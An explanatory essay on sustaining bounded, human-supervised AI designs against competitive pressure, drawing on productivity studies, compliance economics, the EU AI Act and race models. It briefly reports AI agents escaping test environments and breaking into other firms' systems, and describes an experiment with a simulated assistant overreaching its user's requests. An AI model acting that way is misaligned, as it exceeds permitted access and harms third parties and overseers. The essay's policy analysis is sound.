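# Sustaining costlier, safer AI designs through law, industry agreements and professional norms

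## Safer designs, their cost and the case for making everyone pay it

Bounded AI is artificial intelligence whose developers have deliberately limited its autonomy, its scope, how far ahead it plans or which actions it may take. An unrestricted agent, by contrast, plans and acts towards a goal with little human direction. Researchers who fear that people could lose control of very capable agents have proposed bounded designs as a safer course. But a system that waits for a person, or only answers questions, will often do less than an unrestricted agent or cost more per finished job. A company that sells bounded systems while its rivals sell unrestricted ones may therefore lose its customers. Law, agreements among companies and professional norms are three possible ways to keep bounded designs commercially viable.

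### One pile of invoices, three designs

In a company's accounts department, invoices arrive by email, and someone has to match each one to a supplier, assign it to a ledger account and pay it. The design of the software determines how much of that work a person still does.

A tool AI carries out or informs tasks that a person sets and supervises, and pursues no goals of its own. GreaterWrong's *Tool AI* credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example was Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the person driving. In the accounts department, when a clerk asks which supplier record matches an invoice, the software ranks the candidates. The clerk then picks one, makes the entry and sends the money, so a person takes every step that changes the books or the bank balance.

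The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, proposes Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain data and estimate probabilities but would not act to reach goals. Given a question and a candidate answer, it would return the probability that the answer is correct. An accountant could ask how likely it is that an invoice duplicates one the company paid in March, or that a change of bank details is fraudulent, and would get a probability with reasons. The accountant would still have to think of the question, decide what level of risk is too high, and do the paperwork.

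A bounded agent acts within set limits, and Microsoft sells one for processing supplier invoices. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes software that watches a mailbox, extracts amounts and dates from PDF attachments, identifies the supplier, suggests an account for each line and drafts an invoice. It stops for a person's help when it cannot identify the supplier, and it never posts an invoice to the books without a person's approval. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, any supplier record the agent creates starts out blocked, and no invoice from that supplier can go through until someone lifts the block. The clerk no longer has to type in invoices but still makes the decisions that are hard to reverse. An unrestricted agent told to keep suppliers paid at the lowest cost would make those decisions too, and might also renegotiate the payment terms.

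Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Scientist AI has no goals and almost no affordances. The payables agent has a goal of sorts, but its competence is narrow and it is permitted only a few actions. Usage of the term "Tool AI" varies. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) applies it to nearly all systems except those that are at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, so his usage includes Microsoft's agent.

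### The performance penalty

A bounded design's performance penalty is what it gives up in capability, speed, money or saleable uses compared with the best unrestricted design. The literature often uses a slightly wider term, "alignment tax". The entry on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI safety, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people intend), compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developer time, computation and lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's usefulness, where the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

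The penalty for requiring human approval in the accounts department is mostly time. Suppose an invoice takes ten minutes, nine for matching and typing and one for approval. If software does the nine minutes' work in one, the total falls to two minutes. Approval then takes up half the job instead of a tenth, and a rival who drops it finishes in half the time. In general, if the human step takes a share *h* of the original time and software speeds up the rest by a factor *s*, the whole job runs 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. However large *s* becomes, this speedup never exceeds 1/*h*. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. As the software improves, keeping a person in the loop therefore slows the job by a larger proportion compared with full automation, even if the rule requiring that person stays the same.

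In a 2020 talk listed among the references of GreaterWrong's *Alignment tax*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. The first is to reduce it, by advancing the algorithms that are easiest to align or by making existing ones easier to align. The second is to get the relevant actors to pay it. This may mean persuading a single company, but the EA Forum's entry also includes coordination that allows groups to pay together. Law, industry agreements and professional norms fall under the second response, because they leave the tax roughly unchanged and try to change who bears it. Technical progress still matters to them, since it is easier to ask anyone to pay a smaller tax.

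### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known case against relying on bounded designs is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The essay quotes Karnofsky, who illustrates the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The tool then summarises the result for a user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky concluded from this that tools are feasible and should be the default picture of advanced AI. Branwen replies that tools will lose to agents in two ways.

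The economic half of the argument is that customers want results, such as arriving at their destination without having driven, rather than good advice about a route. Human supervisors are also slow. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole system more than twice as fast. Human involvement doesn't necessarily improve quality either. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, human players at first chose most of the moves and later chose among moves that the program suggested. According to Branwen, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games from about 2007.

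The other, less obvious half concerns intelligence. A system that can act can also choose what to learn from, including which parts of an input to process, which training examples to study and which experiment to run next. Suppose a learner must find the cut-off point on a line that separates two classes. If examples are drawn at random, the number it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error it will accept. If the learner picks each example itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time, so the number grows in proportion to log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is around ten examples instead of about a thousand. Branwen's larger illustration is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first trained on records of human games and reached professional strength, then went well past it by playing against itself.

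Branwen also offers a "trivial" proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and merely answer. Branwen concedes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting does not help, and that agents can be harder to build and need more computation to train. However, many of the "actions" on the essay's list, such as attending to one part of an image or tuning a learning rate, happen entirely inside the computer. A rule against paying invoices without approval would not restrict them, so a bounded design could keep a good part of the agent's advantage.

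### What has happened since

The economic half of the argument has held up well. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by typing and clicking, and that in May it released Codex, an autonomous programming agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the laboratories make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Critics of the laboratories wrote the page, but the product launches are consistent with its claim.

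The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In passages that skybrian reposted on the discussion site Tildes, the company says that lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. The number began to climb in 2025, when Claude went from a tool that only suggested code for engineers to copy to an agent that ran code itself. The figures are the company's own, lines of code are a poor measure of value, and the models were improving over the same period, so the change of design cannot explain all of the increase.

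Even the payables agent shows the pressure to skip steps for speed. Microsoft says in its overview that it intends to make some steps optional in time, and in its FAQ that users can already skip email verification when they want faster processing.

The record on intelligence is more mixed. Large language models learned much more from predicting a fixed body of human text than Branwen's picture of a tool stuck with its best guess from a static dataset would suggest. Bengio and colleagues class a model with only that training as not goal-directed, but Branwen argues in a later aside in the essay that text prediction teaches a model to imitate agents. As for choosing experiments, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

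Those gaps may be closing. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, describes an internal test in which Anthropic took 129 moments where a human researcher had gone somewhat off course and asked Claude models for the next step. A judge preferred the November 2025 model's step to the human's 51% of the time, and the April 2026 model's step 64% of the time. The sample favours the models, because the human had room to improve in every case, and the judge was itself a Claude model. The test is therefore only suggestive evidence for the claim about choosing experiments.

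### The reply, premise by premise

Branwen allows that legal regulation, among other things, "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, and adds that the pressure will always be there. The case for sustaining bounded designs starts from that concession. In its general form it runs:

1. The performance penalty is a competitive handicap only if rivals escape it.
2. A rule or norm can bind the rivals that matter.
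3. The bound is enforceable.
4. The loss that remains when everyone pays is tolerable.
5. The arrangement lasts long enough to serve its purpose.

If all five hold, bounded designs can survive in the market although better-performing designs are possible.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for accounting software. If every vendor must keep a human approval step, no vendor loses sales to another by having one. Frontier developers sometimes reason the same way about themselves. Scientific American reports Anthropic's statement that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, which is different from one developer stopping alone. But the premise covers only how a safer design affects a developer's position relative to its rivals. A drone that must wait for an operator is worse at some missions even if the other side's drones must wait too,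 and losses of that kind fall under premise 4.

The number of rivals that matter depends on the market. Bengio and colleagues write that, from the standpoint of game theory, global coordination is the only way out of the race towards more autonomous systems. Premise 2 can require less where only a few companies are near enough to the frontier to take business from one another. It requires more where customers can buy from a country with no such rule, or where the customers are armed forces.

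The technical definitions cause problems for enforcement. If a tool and an agent differ only in the last line of a program, someone can change that line. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has a similar weakness, since a user could create an agent by repeatedly asking a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding back the results. A rule that binds only the developer doesn't cover what users do. Approval rules can also fail to ensure real review. Branwen points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and a clerk who approves every draft unread still complies on paper. However, actions leave records and a system's goals do not, which is a reason to write rules about permitted actions. An auditor can trace what the payables agent did, for example, because it works under its own user identity.

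*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, takes the optimistic view that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of the most powerful systems, because narrow ones already beat people at particular tasks and human researchers with good tools can do a great deal. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real loss. But he argues that people can build the stronger system later, once they can make it safe, whereas a disaster caused by rushing might be permanent. His argument relies on reasoning rather than measurement, and later cures would not help patients who die in the meantime.

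Premise 5 depends on what the waiting is for. If the purpose is to wait until someone can build powerful agents with guarantees, nobody can say how long that will take. Requiring a person's approval becomes harder to sustain over a long wait, because the gain from removing that person grows with every improvement in the software. A limit that companies barely notice in its first year could be what slows them most by its fifth. The premises also trade off against one another. Companies may be able to bear a heavy penalty for two years but not for twenty, and light enforcement may be enough where they gain little by cheating.

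Three instruments might provide the binding force that premise 2 requires. Law works through statutes, regulators and courts, and applies even to companies that never consented. Agreements among companies apply to those that sign, and rely on contracts, audits or the threat that the others will withdraw. Professional norms are expectations that practitioners share, backed only by conscience, reputation and the refusal to cooperate. Anyone arguing for one of these instruments has to state what enforcement they assume, how large a performance penalty they think is bearable and how long they expect the arrangement to last. For a rule about invoices, they would have to state who checks that the clerk really read the draft, how much slower the department may run and how many years the approval step has to stay in place.

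## How much performance a bounded design gives up

No single number can measure how much slower a department or a whole company would run under such a rule, because a bounded design can disadvantage its maker in four ways.

### Four kinds of penalty

Building the limits adds a one-off development cost. For invoice software, engineers have to write the approval screen, the action log and the block on new suppliers. The vendor spreads that cost over all its customers and, once it has paid, saves little by removing the limits. One inspection before sale and a modest fine may therefore be enough to keep the limits in place.

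The company pays extra each time a clerk approves a draft. It could save that money at any time by dropping the step, so for as long as the rule lasts, someone has to keep checking that it hasn't.

A rule can also exclude a whole class of products. If it requires human approval, no vendor it covers can sell an agent that pays suppliers overnight while the office is empty. Those vendors lose all the revenue from customers who want such an agent, and the customers have a reason to look for a seller the rule doesn't cover.

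When a company uses its own models to build the next ones, limiting its research to bounded systems delays each model and the help that model would have given with its successor. Suppose two developers start level, and the unrestricted one improves its models by 5% a month while the bounded one improves them by 4%. The unrestricted developer leads by 12% after one year, 41% after three and 78% after five. If better models also raise the monthly rate, the gap widens faster still. A fine that outweighed the advantage in the first year could be too small by the third. Research use also happens inside the company, where customers and rivals can't see it, so a rule that works for approval screens may fail here even with the same regulator and fines.

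### Separating autonomy from AI in general

Most productivity studies compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), for example, administrators who used an agent to manage access rules worked 43% faster at equal accuracy. But a bounded design might have delivered most of that gain, and only the rest would count as performance given up.

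The same problem limits one of the largest company studies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. By April 2026, merged pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early-2025 level.

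That raw rise includes everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues put the gain from AI at 1.46 times by comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither was significant at the usual 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. None of these figures measures the performance lost by choosing a bounded design. The researchers counted a developer's first use of either Cursor, an AI code editor, or Claude Code, an agent, as the same event, so the study cannot show how much of the gain would remain if the company had only assistants.

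Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) do separate the two in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's usage data, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter with a similar developer who was active a year earlier. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent edits and runs code while the developer watches and approves. An unsupervised agent takes a task, works alone and returns a pull request. The table gives the gain from each, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

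| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Supervised agent | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Unsupervised agent | +658% | +34% | +72% | not reported |

Demirer and colleagues add the effects together, which gives a developer with all three tools about 279 commits for every 100 before. Without the unsupervised agent, the developer would make 245, or 12% fewer. Without either kind of agent, the developer would make 136, or 51% fewer. The 12% is a rough guide to how much output is lost when a person has to watch the agent work, and the 51% to how much is lost when no agents are allowed.

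Both figures are probably too high. A developer without an unsupervised agent could give some of its tasks to a supervised one. The autocomplete figure also comes from people who adopted it in 2022, so the gap between autocomplete and agents reflects about three years of model improvements as well as greater autonomy. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Commits also rose 23%, measured the same way, among developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, which suggests that people tend to take up new tools when they are busy.

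A closer test of the step from assistant to agent found almost no gain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent. Commits rose by only 3% in 117 projects that already used AI code editors, compared with 36% in 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools. The 3% estimate comes from the smaller sample, and its standard error is compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The study could also easily understate what autonomy adds now, because most of the projects adopted agents in mid-2025 and some of the editors may already have had agent features. Code complexity rose by 35% in the projects new to AI and by 43% in the others, which will make the code harder to maintain.

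In a small controlled experiment, autonomy mattered much more. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, asked 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot to spend 40 minutes with it and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, on tasks of the same type. The students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. On the tasks they solved, they spent 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, although tasks done with the agent took about 28 minutes in total once its working time was included. Because the underlying models were of similar strength, this is cleaner evidence on autonomy than a comparison across years. But the sample is tiny, and three of the four authors are affiliated with the agent's maker.

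The two results can both be right. The students worked alone on self-contained problems, whereas in an established project other people have to review and accept the code. Autonomy can greatly speed up the first kind of work and barely affect the second.

### What human approval costs

A few experiments vary the approval step. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required eleven of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

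People who approved every action spent 142 seconds doing so, let through 94% of the required actions and blocked 60% of the unwanted ones. People who decided only on actions that a model had flagged spent 120 seconds, let through 97% and blocked 54%. These are raw averages, and Yan did not test whether the two groups differed reliably. No group used an agent without an approval step, but because the day was scripted, such an agent would have carried out all 18 actions, including the unwanted ones, and taken none of the user's time. Compared with that, approving every action lost 6% of the useful work and took about eight seconds per action, which is more than two hours a day at a thousand actions.

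A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They answered fewer prompts than the people who approved every action, but the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower, mostly because they told the software to ask for permission and then gave it.

Results from other experiments are less clear. In *HiLSVA* (2026), 12 people used a system for visualising scientific data at different levels of autonomy. Average completion time rose with the user's involvement, though the researchers do not consider the difference reliable. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), agents playing a crafting game asked a person for help after a set number of failures. Raising that number saved human time, but on the harder task it lowered the success rate towards the near-zero rate of a fully autonomous agent. Where an agent is not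 yet competent, the bounded design does not lower the success rate, because the agent depends on the person's help to complete the task.

All these figures depend on the approval being real. As *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes, an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. That happened to some extent at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The researchers count this shift as part of the gain from AI, so a rule requiring human review would remove some of that gain. To return to 89% at the new volume, reviewers would have had to examine about 31% more pull requests than they did, and the load on each reviewer had already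 doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mild evidence that the missing reviews did no immediate harm.

### Activity, finished output and profit

The penalty also depends on what one counts. Giving up both supervised and unsupervised agents reduces commits by 51% and releases by about 15%. The releases figure comes from autocomplete alone giving 110 releases for every 130 with supervised agents added, and it assumes that unsupervised agents contribute none. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

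They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work between stages. People have to review code, combine it and prepare it for release, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.25, where zero would mean that code and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage below. If human effort stays fixed, unlimited input can multiply the stage's output by no more than (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). With θ at 0.5, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 26%.

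Requiring a person at the later stages therefore sacrifices little performance for now, since most rivals still have people there too. It would sacrifice more if rivals could automate review and release as well. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, the researchers expect better AI to address these bottlenecks.

Profit doesn't always rise and fall with activity or output. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A company that gave up some of the output would also avoid some of this spending. But when margins are thin, a small increase in costs can greatly reduce profit. A company with revenue of $100 and costs of $90 loses 45% of its profit if its costs rise by 5% and competition keeps it from raising prices. If the same rule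 raises every rival's costs, prices can rise too, and customers then pay much of the increase.

A company's loss from selling bounded software is therefore a poor measure of society's loss. If the company loses a $100,000 contract to an unrestricted rival, most of that money goes to the rival. Society's loss from the bounded design is only what a customer gives up by using it instead of the better product, perhaps $5,000 of clerks' time. A rule that applied to both companies would prevent the transfer, but the customer would still lose the $5,000.

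The error can also be in the opposite direction. The developer of a system that speeds up medical research collects only part of the benefit, so patients may lose more from a delay than the developer does. A company's accounts also leave out harms to other people. One of the unwanted actions in Yan's experiment was a public post that the user was travelling. If a burglar read it, the user would suffer rather than the software's maker.

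### AI research at the laboratories

Most of the figures on the penalty that compounds come from developers. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's report on building the AI model of that name, counts AI involvement in 713 of 739 tasks, or 96.5%. In one category, task generation, staff judged that 35% of the tasks would have been infeasible without AI. Anthropic similarly reports that the number of lines of code its engineers merged began to rise once Claude could run code itself.

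These figures show heavy use, but not how much faster research goes, let alone how much of the speedup comes from autonomy. A task counts as involving AI whether an agent did all of it or a person asked one question. AI inflates lines of code more than any other measure. In the GitHub data, supervised agents raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. A research laboratory may have different bottlenecks from an app developer, but inferring faster progress from more code still calls for caution.

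The research penalty depends heavily on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose supervised agents triple the speed of the research that AI can do, and unsupervised agents quadruple it. A laboratory limited to supervised agents then progresses about 6% more slowly than an unrestricted one if AI can do half of the work, and about 22% more slowly if AI can do 95% of it.

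## When a rule outweighs the gain from breaking it

A company that can estimate how much performance it gives up with a bounded design can decide whether to obey a rule requiring one. It will obey if it would lose more by breaking the rule than by following it.

### The compliance condition

Let *G* be the profit a company forgoes in a year by keeping to the bounded design. Let *p* be the chance that an authority detects a breach and punishes it, and *S* the cost of that punishment to the company. Let *B* be any benefit reserved for companies that comply, such as the right to bid for government contracts. A company that breaks the rule gains *G*, loses *B* and can expect to lose *p* × *S*. It does better by complying when

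*G* < *pS* + *B*.

*G* covers the extra running costs, lost sales and, at a laboratory, slower research that breaking the rule avoids. *S* can include fines, lost sales, damages and higher insurance premiums. *p* is smaller than it first appears, because the authority has to discover the breach, prove it and then win any appeal. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, *p* is only about 51%.

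Suppose a company has a turnover of $50 billion, and autonomy would add $4 billion to its annual profit. A fine of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion. Even if the authority caught every breach, the company would be $2.5 billion better off breaking the rule, so no detection rate would deter it. Now suppose that a company caught breaking the rule is also excluded from a market, which costs it $6 billion in profit. *S* rises to $7.5 billion, and compliance pays once *p* exceeds 4/7.5, or about 53%. The authority with a 51% chance would narrowly fail to deter the company. If compliant companies also received a benefit worth $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 40% and the same authority would succeed.

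A fine of 3% of turnover can deter only breaches that gain a company less than 3% of turnover, however many inspectors the authority hires. Such a fine may be enough to stop vendors from removing an approval screen, since removing it saves them little, but it is not enough to stop them from selling a whole class of banned products worth 8% of turnover, as in the example.

### What the European Union can impose

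The EU's AI Act allows both kinds of sanction against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The sanctions enforce duties that include testing, monitoring and incident reporting. These duties don't require a model to be bounded, so the Act is more a test of the sanctions than of a rule on autonomy.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The fine must also be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it, so the expected fine is lower than the ceiling. The Act's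 fines for prohibited practices are higher, reaching 7% of turnover according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For the company in the earlier example, that would be $3.5 billion, still less than it gains from autonomy.

Market restrictions could cost far more. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refused could be fined again under Article 101. The $6 billion loss in the example would follow only if the provider complied or its customers left anyway. Many business customers probably would leave, since few would want to depend on a model that the Commission was trying to remove.

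The Act also gives the Commission ways to raise *p*. It can demand documents under *Article 91*. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

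These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

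The first hard cases came from incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. The inquiry still seems to have been at the information-gathering stage. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried a Reuters item, based on Bloomberg's reporting, saying that the two companies were expected to face investigations. No fine or market restriction under these provisions had become public by then.

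Detection looks difficult even with these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. They also call on the Commission to escalate, if necessary, to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

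Delay also weakens a sanction. The news report *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) describes an investigation under the EU's Digital Services Act that began in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings in December 2026, with a final decision still to come. If the company in the example broke its rule for those 32 months, it would gain about $10.7 billion, against a sanction of $7.5 billion. Even if detection were certain, exclusion would have to last more than 18 months to outweigh the gain. Cases under the AI Act may move faster, but the Commission has not yet completed one against a general-purpose provider.

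### A race with one winner

The compliance condition takes *G* as given, but in practice *G* depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this in a simple way. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

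A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. The cut also lowers that payoff by ε/*n*, because the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning and a win now carries ε more risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

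Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies the formulas to four cases. A higher μ means skill counts for more relative to cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Disaster risk: no capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
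| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. Information raises the risk in every row, because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners. An authority needs information about the teams to detect violations, but it can inspect them in confidence, which raises *p* without telling any team how close its rivals are.

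The model has no regulator, but adding one is easy. With two teams, full enmity, μ = 1 and no information, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. A rule that held both to full safety would leave their chances of winning unchanged and double that payoff to 0.5. A team that broke the rule alone would do best by cutting safety to about 0.82, which would raise its payoff to 0.54. An expected sanction (*pS*) of a little over 4% of the prize would therefore keep both teams at full safety.

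With five teams, each team's payoff at full safety is 0.2, and a team that alone breaks the rule can raise its payoff to 0.36. To deter this, the expected sanction has to be worth about 16% of the prize, nearly four times as much. An authority restraining many rivals needs a stronger sanction for each one, as well as more inspectors.

### Safety gains that companies spend on performance

A 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and co-authors gives a reason to doubt that companies would need less of a push if safety were cheaper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the paper's model into a web app, explains this with a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A technical breakthrough in safety shifts the curve, so a company can get the same performance with less risk. But it can instead build a more capable system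 at the old level of risk.

Suppose software that pays invoices without approval misdirects one payment in 1,000, and a new check halves the error rate. The vendor could keep the improvement, or it could drop some other checks so that the software runs faster and errors return to one in 1,000. If its rivals drop checks, the vendor will face pressure to follow. Economists call this risk compensation. It also happens with seat belts, where it usually cancels only part of the benefit, but in this example competition can cancel all of it.

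The result changes when companies are already at a performance boundary, where further gains are too expensive to pursue. They can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so risk falls. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at the boundary, so in the model small safety improvements can help most where companies are least careful. Modeling Cooperation also describes a case in which a breakthrough makes total risk higher than before, but considers its assumptions too restrictive for this to be likely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research pushes the boundary outwards, which would let companies trade some of the added safety for performance again.

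Making safety cheaper therefore does not remove the need for a rule. It can even raise *G* if it mainly makes unrestricted agents easier to sell. A legal ceiling on performance would work like the technical boundary, because companies under it could not use a safety improvement to build a more powerful system.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies two companies that work on the same product in turn. A developer builds a general-purpose model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as processing invoices, and can invest further in its safety. The companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both, and a company that cannot profitably meet its minimum abandons the product.

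In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product therefore reaches a safety level of 0.5 without any rule. The table shows the outcome under three rules, two of which Laufer and colleagues use as examples.

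| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 lowers safety, even though the product would exceed it without the rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 or sell nothing, so it stops investing and leaves all the work to the specialist. The specialist barely breaks even and has no reason to go further than the rule requires. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one at or above 0.5 cannot reduce safety.

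A strict minimum for the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit. If the regulator binds both companies, safety doubles and each earns a third more than without any rule. They could not have reached this outcome by promising each other to invest more, because the specialist moves last and would do better by breaking its promise, and the developer knows that. The rule makes the promise credible. With these costs, however, a minimum above 2 would leave no profit to share, and the companies would drop the product.

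The paper's fuller model lets companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, and combining safety and performance costs little enough that both companies would invest in both without a rule, there is always some weak rule that lowers safety. A rule that binds only the developer never has this effect. In 49,686 simulated games, letting the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue did not remove the problem. Rules on both companies can make both better off under similar conditions, but not always when investing in safety makes performance much cheaper, because the market then already rewards the two together.

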